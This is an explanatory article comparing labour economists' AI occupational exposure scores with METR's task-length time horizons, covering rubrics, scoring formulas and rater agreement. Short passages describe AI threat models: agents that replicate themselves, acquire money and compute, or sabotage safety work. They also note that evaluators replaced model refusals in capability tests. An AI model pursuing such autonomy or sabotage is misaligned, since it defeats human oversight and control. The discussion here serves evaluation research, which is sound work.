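# Occupational Exposure Scores and Task-Length Benchmarks as Measures of AI Capability

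## What the two measures count and the terms they use

Occupational exposure scores and task-length benchmarks are two ways to quantify what AI systems can do. Labour economists produce exposure scores by breaking occupations into tasks and estimating whether AI could save workers a large part of the time each task takes. Machine-learning evaluators produce task-length benchmarks by giving AI systems tasks that skilled people have already completed under timed conditions, then working out how long a task can take people before the systems fail more often than they succeed. The two measures seem more similar than they are because both use human working time as their unit.

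Suppose a company's billing software charges some customers twice, and a developer would need four hours to find and fix the fault without AI. An economist wants to know whether she could finish in two hours or less with a language model and leave the code in as good a state. An evaluator tests whether an AI system can do the job without the developer. He gives it the code and a description of the fault, lets it run, and then uses an automatic test to check whether the double charges have stopped.

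The economist treats the four hours as time that AI might save. The evaluator treats them as an indication of how hard the job is, and the score is the same whether the AI system takes ten minutes or most of a day. The two answers can also differ. A model that points the developer to the right file in the first minute may save her most of the afternoon, even if it can't write the repair. A system that repairs half of such faults on its own may save her no time if she has to read every line to check whether the repair worked.

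### The economists' question

Economists knew by the 1990s that industries which took up computers also employed more graduates. They called this skill-biased technical change, but the term didn't explain why it happened. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, looked for the mechanism by taking a "machine's-eye" view of work, as a series of tasks such as moving an object or resolving a discrepancy. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people can do it but nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a personal cheque. They argued that computers would replace workers in routine tasks and make them more productive in nonroutine ones. They also pointed out that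 a machine can take over part of a job without reproducing everything a person does. Cash machines, for example, took over much of the bank teller's work even though they couldn't verify a signature.

Both nonroutine examples are now out of date, because later software learned from data without anyone writing down the rules. Economists still analyzed work task by task, but they needed a new way to decide which tasks a machine could do. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) lists several attempts. Frey and Osborne labelled the automation potential of some occupations and trained a classifier to predict the rest. Webb compared the text of patents with task descriptions. Felten and colleagues linked AI capabilities to the abilities each occupation requires, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote a rubric for scoring how suitable work activities are for machine learning.

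Eloundou and colleagues followed the last of these approaches and wrote a rubric for language models. A task is exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a worker needs to do it at equal quality. Equal quality means that whoever receives the result would not notice or care that AI had helped. They call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it partly because annotators could interpret it easily, and partly because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates and wanted a high threshold to allow for that.

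The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used contains 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, each a short statement attached to one occupation. For computer systems engineers, one such statement is "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems." O\*NET marks some tasks as core to the occupation and others as supplemental. It also links many tasks to broader work activities, which can be too broad to rate. For example, executing financial transactions covers both the casino cashier who cashes cheques at a window and the online merchant who emails a confirmation. Economists had already used the database to count the jobs that could move abroad or into workers' homes, as *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) recounts, and AI exposure scores use the same method.

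A rater, either a person or a language model, reads each task statement and assigns one of three labels: no exposure, exposure to a language model alone, or exposure only with additional software. The labels are converted to a score from 0 to 1, written β. Tasks that would need the additional software count for a fraction, usually one half, called the integration credit, δ. An exposure index averages these task ratings for each occupation.

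### The evaluators' question

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), an early METR study, examined a cluster of abilities it called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has these abilities to the extent that it can make money, use the money to get computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and change its approach when a plan fails. Benchmarks at the time gave little information about these abilities because they mostly used short exercises such as multiple-choice tests, while the risk depends on what a system does in a real environment.

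So the evaluators tested agents. An agent is a language model given tools and run in a loop so that it can act over many steps. A controlling program, called the scaffold, sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes its reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold executes the command and adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats. To fix the billing fault, an agent might search the code for the charging routine, edit it, run the tests, read the error message and try again.

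A test of an agent therefore tests a particular model in a particular scaffold. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their evaluations put no upper limit on the risk from a model, since better scaffolding or further training could make the same model a more capable agent. They also wanted to measure ability rather than willingness, so when a model refused an unethical step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would make a plan, and the run continued.

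To follow progress over years, evaluators also needed a scale of difficulty that covered both trivial and very hard tasks. Ordinary benchmark scores stop being informative once models approach 100%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used the time a task takes a skilled person, an idea they credit to a 2023 essay by Richard Ngo, with similar concepts in earlier work by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. Their co-author David Rein explained why he preferred time to other scales in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He said that models could answer olympiad mathematics questions that very few people can, yet failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein suspected that the length of a task, apart from the expertise it needs, more closely reflects the number of actions it requires, and so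 something like agency. He called this an open area.

A benchmark's task suite is the fixed collection of tasks it runs agents on. Kwa and colleagues' suite had 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, the agent picks out the shell script from four file names. In a nine-minute task, it fixes the input files of a molecular simulation, and in an eight-hour task, it rewrites part of a program for testing trading strategies to try to make it thirty times faster. A suite is fixed only within a version. METR (2026) expanded this one to 228 tasks in January 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a November revision with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

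Each task needs a human baseline, the measured or estimated time that a skilled person takes to complete it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks under roughly the same instructions as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For the remaining tasks, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. The paid professionals start without knowing the project, so the baseline is closer to the time a new hire or freelancer would need than to the time of someone familiar with it. If the developer in the billing example has maintained that code for years, her four hours would be too short for a baseline.

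Evaluators use the baselines and the agents' successes and failures to calculate a time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate (50% unless another is given). The two hours in a "two-hour time horizon" are the time the task takes humans, not how long the agent runs. The doubling time is how long the best available time horizon takes to double.

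The two measures use the word "task" differently. Unlike an O\*NET statement about monitoring a system, a benchmark task has a starting point, a duration and a pass mark. It must also be one coherent piece of work. By METR's account, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Short statements let an exposure index cover the whole labour market, while benchmark tasks cost far more to produce. Rein estimated that timing people on the main set cost tens of thousands of dollars, or possibly the low hundreds of thousands, and said that creating the tasks cost even more. Partly for that reason, the suite mostly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a program can check the answer. Those fields also matter most to the dangers METR studies.

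### Five claims that are easy to confuse

"AI can do this job" might mean any of five things, and the billing fault is enough to separate them.

It might mean that AI could speed the developer up if she had the tool and used it well, which is what an exposure score estimates.

It might mean that an agent could complete the repair alone. A time horizon is evidence about this claim, at a stated success rate and for work that resembles the task suite. Even if the claim is true, the company might not be able to hand the work over. METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Estimating a speed-up from a time horizon would require measuring how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

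The claim might instead be that the developer does use AI for such repairs. Evidence for this comes from observed usage, the records of which tasks people use an AI product for. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* notes that researchers have matched requests to the chatbot Claude with O\*NET's task statements, and requests to ChatGPT with O\*NET's work activities. Such records show that somebody asked for help, but not that the help saved time.

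Adoption is a decision by the firm, which has to buy the product, connect it to its code, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. It differs from use, since developers can consult a chatbot at a firm that has adopted nothing, or ignore licences their firm has paid for. Eloundou and colleagues do not predict when adoption will happen, and they list social, economic and regulatory conditions that could prevent a technically feasible time saving from ever occurring.

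The last question is whether the company ends up employing fewer developers, more of them, or the same number doing different work. The definition of exposure does not settle this, because Eloundou and colleagues deliberately count both helping a worker and replacing one as exposure. Cheaper repairs might lead the company to cut staff, or to commission software it could not previously afford.

The first two claims are harder to separate in practice than in theory. When Eloundou and colleagues labelled tasks themselves, they found that whether the AI could halve the time a task takes corresponded closely to whether it could do the core of the task or nearly all of it. A rater who considers a speed-up may therefore be partly judging whether the AI could do the work.

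### Agreement and validity

Rater agreement is the degree to which different raters give the same task the same label. Validity is how far a score measures what people say it measures. Raters can agree even when their scores are not valid, just as two cooks who weigh the same 500 grams of flour on a scale that reads 200 grams too heavy will both get 700 grams every time.

A measure can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. If a teacher ranked pupils' reading ability by shoe size, the results would be very repeatable. Across a whole primary school they would even correlate with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but they would be useless within a single class, where the children are about the same age.

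Exposure ratings could be wrong even when raters agree. Two raters who know language models well but know little about nursing might make the same mistakes about nursing tasks. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators knew the models but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and they do not treat either the human labels or the model's labels as the ground truth. They also raise a more basic doubt, that occupations may not divide cleanly into tasks and that a task list may leave out skills workers use without naming them. They write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the list misrepresents how people work.

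Time horizons depend less on opinion, since most benchmark tasks have an automatic success test. But human time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI, and the task suite may be a poor sample of the work people care about. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common unit for comparing very different tasks, and takes the clear trend in time horizons as a sign that they measure something real. The trend is some evidence, but a quantity can rise steadily without measuring AI capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recommend reading every time horizon alongside diagnostic plots that help assess its validity.

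We have no better instrument for checking either measure. In the interview with Rein, AXRP host Daniel Filan describes how early thermometer makers had the same problem. They needed something that always had the same temperature, but had no thermometer to confirm that it did. They found that steam was steadier than boiling water, whose temperature differs between the first bubbles and a rolling boil. For measures of AI, the candidates for a similar reference are outcomes that a good score should match, such as the time workers save in experiments or the success of agents in ordinary jobs.

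### Dangerous autonomy

One use of these measures is to warn of dangerous autonomy, an AI system's ability to carry out, without human help, long courses of action that could cause severe harm or escape human control. A system could have this ability without ever using it.

It usually takes one of four forms. In automated AI research, agents take over the work of improving AI, and progress may become too fast for people to check the results. In a large cyber operation, an agent carries out break-ins or extortion against many targets at once. In resource acquisition, an agent earns or steals money and buys computing power to run more copies of itself. In sabotage, an agent trusted with real work quietly damages it, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that agents inside AI companies would do this to safety work.

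METR chose the fields in its task suite with such dangers in mind, whereas the economists built exposure indexes to study the labour market. That history does not settle which measure gives the better warning. Three questions bear on this: how anyone can validate exposure ratings when the rater is a language model, how far one can trust a time horizon both as a number and as a guide to work outside the task suite, and which measure better tracks dangerous autonomy when the two give different answers.

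## How an exposure index scores occupations

O\*NET's task statements give little detail. One for acute care nurses covers setting up and monitoring ventilators and catheters, but it doesn't include how long the task takes, how often a nurse does it, or what counts as doing it well. A rater has to fill in those details from general knowledge and then judge whether AI could halve the time the task takes, even though nobody has measured that time.

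Eloundou and colleagues turned thousands of such statements into a score for each occupation. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) call these scores the dominant benchmark in the field.

### From a task statement to a label

Eloundou and colleagues told raters to picture a worker with average expertise who has a language model, a laptop with ordinary accessories, and any software or hardware that the task statement mentions, but no other physical tools. The model reads and writes text, can take in up to about 2,000 words of context, and has no information from the past year unless the worker supplies it. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 models at the time of the labelling.

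With that worker in mind, the rater picks one of four labels:

- E0, no exposure. The model cannot halve the time at equal quality, or using it makes the result worse. Tasks that need a lot of human contact, such as demonstrations in person, also belong here.
- E1, direct exposure. The model alone, through a chat window, can at least halve the time. Examples are translating, editing, writing code and summarizing a document of medium length.
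- E2, exposure through added software. The model alone may not be enough, but it is "easy to imagine" software built on it that would halve the time. Such software might search a company's records, fetch current facts from the internet or summarize documents of more than 2,000 words.
- E3, exposure with images. The time falls significantly if the worker also has a system that can view, caption and create still images.

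E3 exists only to make labelling easier. Eloundou and colleagues merged it with E2 in all their analyses.

Raters also received some worked examples, which show how much judgement the labels require. Cleaning and repairing faulty equipment, a task for inspectors, gets E0 because more than half of it is manual work. Prescribing medication, a task for allergists, gets E2 because a model could suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, but a person still has to make the final decision. Booking a restaurant table is E2 even though booking software already exists and, according to the explanation, a language model may add nothing to it. Negotiating a contract is E2 because each side could type out its position and let a model settle the dispute, if everyone agreed to work that way. Applying theory to create new technology, a task for computer scientists, gets E1 on the grounds that a model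 can learn the theory in training and the rest fits into a prompt.

Only the explanation for the inspectors comes close to estimating time. The explanation for the computer scientists covers what a model could know, without estimating whether a scientist with a chatbot would invent things twice as fast. This matters because GPT-4's labels change with the rubric's wording, the order of its parts and the examples in it, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge.

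### Who assigned the labels

The human raters mostly labelled O\*NET's 2,087 broader work activities rather than its tasks. Eloundou and her co-authors labelled the activities that clearly needed strength or dexterity. Contractors who had reviewed GPT models' output for OpenAI labelled the others and a subset of the tasks. The researchers then applied the activity labels to the linked tasks. The raters generally didn't know which occupations an activity came from.

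An early version of GPT-4 rated a different list, which contained every pairing of a task with an occupation. Its prompt was a slightly altered version of the rubric. The researchers had adjusted that prompt to bring the model's ratings closer to a sample of human labels, so some of the agreement between the two sets of ratings comes from that adjustment.

GPT-4 also rated how much of each task a language model could complete without a person, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.94 between these automation ratings and the task exposure scores, so GPT-4's ratings hardly distinguished between speeding up a worker and doing the work alone.

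### From labels to a score for the occupation

Eloundou and colleagues summarize an occupation's labels in three ways. They call the scores α, β and ζ (zeta). If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with each label, then:

α = E1

β = E1 + ½ × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, of which two are E1, five are E2 and three are E0. Then α is 0.20, β is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45, and ζ is 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70. The three scores use the same labels and differ only in how much an E2 task counts.

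None of these scores measures the share of working time that AI would save. If the ten tasks took equal time and AI exactly halved the time for each E1 task, the worker would save 10% of her hours. If all the software for the E2 tasks were also built and halved their time too, she would save 35%. A task is labeled exposed if its time can be cut by at least half, so the savings could be larger, but the labels don't record by how much.

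The half in the formula for β is the integration credit, δ. Eloundou and colleagues chose one half to allow for the investment needed to build the software or connect the model to a firm's systems. As Mouchel and colleagues point out, no data could show that one half is correct, because δ expresses how much unrealized potential should count as exposure today. That depends on what the index is for. An agency deciding which workers to retrain this year might set δ near 0, since those workers can't use software that doesn't exist yet, while a ministry planning university places for the next decade might set it near 1. The choice of δ also changes how many workers an index counts as exposed.

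Counting every task equally is another choice. A task that fills most of the week then has the same influence as one that comes up twice a year. Mouchel and colleagues use a more general formula, which has room for both choices:

task β = 1 for E1, δ for E2 or E3, and 0 for E0

occupation β = π₁β₁ + π₂β₂ + … + πₙβₙ

Here β₁ to βₙ are the scores of the occupation's n tasks, and π₁ to πₙ are the shares of working time spent on each, which add up to 1. Mouchel and colleagues estimate the shares from O\*NET's surveys of how relevant each task is and how often workers do it. With equal shares, setting δ to 0 gives α, setting it to one half gives the usual β, and setting it to 1 gives ζ.

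In the ten-task example, suppose the three E0 tasks take up 60% of the week, the five E2 tasks 30% and the two E1 tasks 10%. Then β is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, a little over half the earlier figure, although the labels are the same.

Eloundou and colleagues did not have data on the share of work time each task takes. In their occupation averages, they gave O\*NET's core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If the two E1 tasks in the example were supplemental and the other eight were core, β would be 0.39. They also tried O\*NET's ratings of how important each task is and found no significant change in their results overall. They admit that ignoring importance produces some odd scores, such as a reasonably high one for barbers. Their lists of the most exposed occupations weight all tasks equally, unlike the averages, so anyone who reuses the numbers has to check which weighting was used.

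### The 2023 results

Four figures from the study became well known. They describe the models of 2023, and each is narrower than it sounds.

About 80% of US workers are in an occupation with at least 10% of its tasks exposed. Eloundou and colleagues calculated this from β, so an occupation can reach 10% with a fifth of its tasks at E2 and the rest at E0. A chatbot alone would not have halved the time needed for any task in such an occupation. They also gave everyone in an occupation the same score, whatever their particular job involved.

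About 19% of workers are in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed, which here means a β of at least 0.5. The ten-task occupation would not qualify because its β is 0.45, even though seven of its tasks have an exposed label. An occupation with every task labeled E2 would have a β of exactly 0.5 and would qualify.

Human raters labeled 15% of O\*NET's task statements E1, meaning that workers could do the task much faster with the model alone, and GPT-4 labeled 14% E1. These percentages are not shares of the hours that Americans work, because a statement about a rare occupation counts as much as one about an occupation with millions of workers.

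With added software, the share of tasks rated as exposed rises to between 47% and 56%. Human raters produced the lower figure and GPT-4 the higher one, so the range is the difference between two sets of ratings rather than a margin of error. Most of these tasks are rated E2, which means a rater could imagine suitable software, whether or not anyone was building it.

The version of the study published in *Science* in 2024 puts more emphasis on the difference between the model and the software around it. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that language models with simple interfaces could affect over half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs, and that this share rises to just over 46% of jobs when current and likely future software is included. Almost all of the higher estimate therefore depends on software that developers build around the models.

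Occupations tend to score higher when more of their work consists of text, code and data. On the β measure, the human raters scored survey researchers highest, at 84%, followed by writers, interpreters and public relations specialists. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and athletes, had no exposed tasks on any measure. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, a 2026 paper that averages the same task scores over broad occupational groups, gives 0.07 for construction and extraction and 0.74 for computer and mathematical occupations. Better-paid occupations also tend to score higher, though there are many exceptions.

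### What the older indices rate

The indices that came before this one also use O\*NET, but they take different things from it.

| Index | What gets a rating | Where the rating comes from | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 70 occupations, extended to 702 | Researchers' yes-or-no labels and a classifier | Machines could do the whole job |
| Webb | Verb–noun pairs in task statements | Titles of AI patents | Patents describe similar actions |
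| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2,069 work activities | Crowd workers with a 23-part rubric | The work suits machine learning |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 52 human abilities | Crowd workers' links to ten AI applications | The job relies on abilities close to what AI does |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 19,265 tasks | People and GPT-4 | AI could halve the time of many tasks |

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) judged whole occupations. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They labelled only the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They then trained a classifier on these labels, using nine O\*NET variables that describe obstacles to automation, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it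 to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. To test the classifier, they repeatedly trained it on half of the labels and predicted the other half. It scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This is good evidence that the labels followed a pattern in the nine variables, but the test didn't check whether the labels were right.

Webb used patents instead of opinions. He took verb-noun pairs from the titles of AI patents, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's task statements. An occupation scores high if many of its pairs have a match. *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation*, a 2024 study that relies on Webb's scores, explains that he reports them as percentiles, so they rank occupations against each other and do not measure a share of an occupation's work. In *AI and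 jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) say the method has the advantage of tracking technology that somebody has developed, and is easier to inspect than most text-matching. But inventors patent some kinds of technology more than others. Steele and Cruz suggest that robotic and scientific tools are easier to patent than products built on a language model, which would explain why wastewater treatment operators come first in Webb's ranking.

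Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had crowd workers score work activities for "suitability for machine learning". Their rubric's 23 items include whether data are available, how rule-based the work is and how much depends on the outcome. High stakes lower the score. Eloundou and colleagues' rubric counts stakes only if they affect speed or quality, so a task like prescribing drugs can score high on it and low on Brynjolfsson's.

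Felten, Raj and Seamans base their index on ratings of abilities rather than tasks. *Follow the money*, a 2024 paper that uses the index for comparison, explains that crowd workers judged how closely each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition, relates to each of 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten ratings, and an occupation's score depends on how much it uses each ability. *Follow the money* objects that abilities are too general to refer to specific job tasks. Steele and Cruz find that lawyers and teachers rank among the most exposed, because the index gives heavy weight to verbal and explanatory abilities.

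Two indices can score the same occupation very differently. GPT-4 rated all of mathematicians' tasks E1, which gives the occupation a β of 1.00, the highest possible. Frey and Osborne put its probability of automation at 4.7% and ranked it the 135th least automatable of 702 occupations. The human raters who used Eloundou and colleagues' rubric were in between. They rated none of the tasks E0, but mathematicians were not among their top five occupations by β, so the raters must have rated many of the tasks E2.

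The two scores differ partly because the studies are ten years apart and partly because they measure different things. Frey and Osborne count a job as automatable only if equipment could do all of it, and their classifier treats originality as an obstacle to automation. GPT-4 judged whether a mathematician with a chatbot could do each task in half the time. Both scores could in theory be right, because a mathematician could do everything twice as fast and still be impossible to replace.

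Other differences are harder to explain. Morticians rank second in Steele and Cruz's replication of the machine-learning suitability index, while Frey and Osborne give funeral directors and morticians a probability of computerisation of only 0.20. One reason may be that the suitability scores are so close together. On a scale from 1 to 5, every occupation falls between 2.83 and 3.91, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so small changes in a few ratings can move an occupation far up or down the ranking.

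The indices overlap. Eloundou and colleagues found that the older scores and wages together account for between 60% and 72% of the variation in their scores. In that analysis, the index by Felten and colleagues had almost no relation to theirs. Steele and Cruz, however, found that these two indices were among the most similar of the seven they compared. The results are compatible because Eloundou and colleagues used an earlier version of the Felten scores and held all the other indices constant, which can hide a similarity that several indices share. Steele and Cruz compared the indices in pairs.

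Even a close match between these two indices would be weaker evidence than it looks. Yu (2026) notes in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* that both use O\*NET information, so they are not wholly independent. If O\*NET describes an occupation badly, both could be wrong in the same way.

The choice of index can change whether high-paid or low-paid workers appear more exposed. In Steele and Cruz's comparison, exposure rises with salary in the indices published since 2020, falls with salary in Frey and Osborne's, and has no relation to salary in the suitability index. A government that wanted to help the most exposed workers would therefore fund different people depending on the index it used.

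### What the scores leave out

A weighted average treats tasks as separate items, but in most jobs tasks depend on earlier ones. Suppose a market researcher spends a week writing a questionnaire, three weeks on interviews and a week on the report. If AI halves the time for both writing tasks, two of her three tasks are E1 and her β with equal weights is 0.67, but the project only shortens from five weeks to four. If the AI-written questionnaire contains a misleading question, she may also have to repeat the interviews, and the rating for questionnaire-writing doesn't include that extra time. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge such dependencies, and that some parts of a task are easier to automate than others, but their scores don't account for either.

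Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that every exposure measure starts from the tasks of a work process as it currently exists, whereas important technologies usually change the process. If a firm redesigned its research so that software interviewed people and updated the findings as the answers came in, "write the report" might no longer be a separate task. We could then learn nothing from that task's old exposure score about what happened to the researcher.

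Raters can easily miss the time it takes to check a model's output, too. In principle the rubric includes this time, because a worker who has to deliver equal quality must find and correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a legal memo takes an hour to write and a model drafts it in two minutes. The task is exposed if the lawyer needs 20 minutes to check the draft, but not if she needs 40. A rater who sees a one-line task statement can't know which figure is closer to the truth, and the rubric has no separate step for estimating checking time. Eloundou and colleagues do raise the problem when they discuss adoption, writing that the models' usefulness in law depends on whether lawyers can trust the output without going back to the original documents.

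Defining equal quality by what the recipient would notice or care about may make this worse. Read literally, the definition means that a memo citing an invented precedent qualifies as equal in quality as long as the client doesn't look up the precedent.

Finally, the scores have no expiry date. E1 refers to a particular generation of models, so it goes out of date as models change. E2 refers to software that someone could build, with no deadline, so a task can stay at E2 for decades without anyone being able to say that the rating was wrong. Eloundou and colleagues warned that their projections might change as the technology advanced. According to Mouchel and colleagues, economists were still using the 2023 scores in employment research in 2026, partly because nobody had designed the measurement to be repeated.

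*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), by the same three researchers, keeps the four labels but rewrites their definitions for current agents. In the rubric of *Who Counts as Exposed?*, the worker's AI system can plan, browse the web and use office software through the worker's own account. Fetching current facts from the internet was an example of added software in 2023, but the basic system now does it.

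Some exposure scores have fallen sharply even as AI has improved. Court reporters had a β of 0.96 in GPT-4's 2023 ratings, but they have 0.21 in one version of the new index by Mouchel and colleagues. The new raters had to identify the part of each task that takes the most time, and the biggest falls were generally in work that is physical or happens in real time with other people. The drop can't be attributed to any one cause, because the models doing the rating had also changed and the researchers had adjusted this version to match observed usage. Mouchel and colleagues now plan to date every release of their index and keep the old ones, so that users can compare scores task by task.

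## Do human and model raters agree on exposure?

At one minute per statement, a person would need about 320 hours, or eight working weeks, to rate all 19,265 statements in O\*NET. Language models make much larger rating efforts practical. For their November 2026 index, Mouchel and colleagues collected roughly 263,000 ratings from seven models, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor. One person working at the same pace would need more than two years to produce that many ratings.

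Eloundou and colleagues presented the human ratings, not GPT-4's, as their main results. Some later studies used GPT-4's ratings as their main measure instead, including one by Yu in November 2026 that left out the human ratings.

A model rates tasks based on what its training text implied about the job and about AI, rather than on measurements of how long people take to do them. The text about AI includes product announcements and mostly describes systems older than the model doing the rating. The wording of the prompt can also change the ratings. The labels are coarse, so a task scores 0 if a chatbot saves 45% of the time and 1 if it saves 55%. Published ratings also stay the same as AI changes.

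### GPT-4 and the first human raters

Eloundou and colleagues published how often GPT-4 and the human raters gave a task the same label, and how strongly their scores correlated. The last column of the table corrects the agreement rate for chance, based on how often each side used each label.

| What the two sides had to agree on | Same answer | Correlation | Agreement beyond chance (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
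| Whether a chatbot alone is enough (α) | 80.8% | 0.22 | about 0.23 |
| Which of the three labels applies (β) | 65.6% | 0.59 | about 0.44 |
| Whether the task is exposed at all (ζ) | 82.1% | 0.65 | about 0.64 |

The 80.8% agreement in the top row is almost no evidence that GPT-4 and the human raters apply the E1 label to the same tasks. E1 is the label for tasks that a chatbot alone can speed up enough to count as exposed, and the human raters gave it to only 15% of tasks. A rater who never used E1 would therefore have agreed with them 85% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did.

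Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-4 labeled 14% of tasks E1, and the human raters labeled 15% E1. If both had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both have chosen E1 for 0.15 × 0.14 = 2.1% of tasks and both have chosen something else for 0.85 × 0.86 = 73.1%, so chance agreement is 75.2%. Observed agreement was 80.8%, which gives a κ of (0.808 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752), or about 0.23, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

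Based on the same figures, the human raters would label 150 out of 1,000 tasks as E1, meaning a chatbot alone would halve the time, and GPT-4 would label 140. Only about 49 tasks would get the label from both, so GPT-4 agreed with about a third of the human E1 labels. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed much more often on whether AI could help at all, with or without extra software.

To judge these values, we would need to know how closely human raters agree with each other. A κ of 0.44 would be disappointing if pairs of human raters usually reached 0.8, but excellent if they usually reached 0.4. Eloundou and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this figure, but it does compare GPT-4's ratings under two slightly different wordings of the rubric. GPT-4 gave 76% of tasks the same label, out of three, under both wordings, and the average occupation's score fell from 0.33 to 0.26 with the second.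 The two sets of ratings agreed on whether a task was exposed at all 82.4% of the time, hardly more often than GPT-4 agreed with people.

Agreement is higher for whole occupations than for individual tasks. Averaging over many tasks cancels some of the raters' unrelated mistakes, and nearly any rater can tell that a translator is more exposed than a roofer. Human and GPT-4 ratings differ more in professional work. In the occupations that need the most preparation, such as law and pharmacy, people labelled 23% of tasks E1 and GPT-4 labelled 13%. Counting exposure through added software raises the human figure to 63% and GPT-4's to 76%. GPT-4 labelled every task as exposed in 86 occupations, and the human raters did so in 15.

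Eloundou and colleagues noticed that raters had trouble with some kinds of task, but didn't study the disagreements systematically. The difficult tasks included work such as meetings, where AI could help only if several people changed their habits, and work such as counselling, where rules or norms call for human judgement. Raters also struggled with tasks that older software can already do.

None of the raters worked in the occupations they rated, so they could not settle such cases from experience. Eloundou and colleagues accept that good labels require people who do the work or know it in depth. Even if GPT-4 had matched the human raters perfectly, this would show only that it could reproduce the guesses of people who understood AI.

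### Other models with the same rubric

Exposure labels depend on the model that applies the rubric as well as on the rubric itself. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three newer models the same rubric and the same tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and label agreement was as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51% as high risk. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. Both models date from 2025, so progress in AI can't explain the difference.

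*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yin and her co-authors found the most disagreement over supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work, and stable results for purely physical and purely linguistic work.

Another rubric produced far more agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) measures exposure by whether AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning, and the scores of three models correlated with one another at about 0.97. The rubric scores physically infeasible tasks as zero. Across all tasks, each model's scores also correlated at more than 0.9 with Eloundou and colleagues' β. When the physically infeasible tasks were excluded, that correlation dropped to around 0.4.

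Some drop is normal, since removing extreme scores weakens a correlation and the two rubrics measure different things. But the size of the drop suggests that much of the agreement between exposure indices is about which tasks are physical, which is little help to a government deciding whether to retrain accountants or paralegals.

### A blinded audit with four people

In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compared a language model's ratings with those of several people, though on a different question from exposure. The model scored all 19,265 task statements from 0 to 100 on whether the worker produces something or judges it, without seeing the occupation titles. High scores mean execution, such as writing code, and low scores mean evaluation, such as auditing. Complex surgery counts as execution even though it isn't routine.

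Gan then drew 200 statements at random, covering 180 occupations, and asked four people to score them under the same definition. They did not see the titles, the model's scores or each other's answers. He averaged their scores without trying to resolve disagreements, because resolving them might have pulled the benchmark towards the model's scores.

The four human raters disagreed a lot. Their average scores ranged from 55.5 to 74.3, and two raters typically differed by 24 points on the same statement. The average correlation between two raters was 0.52. The model's score correlated 0.81 with the mean of all four (95% interval 0.75 to 0.86) and differed from it by 12 points on average. Two other models, Doubao and Gemini, did about as well.

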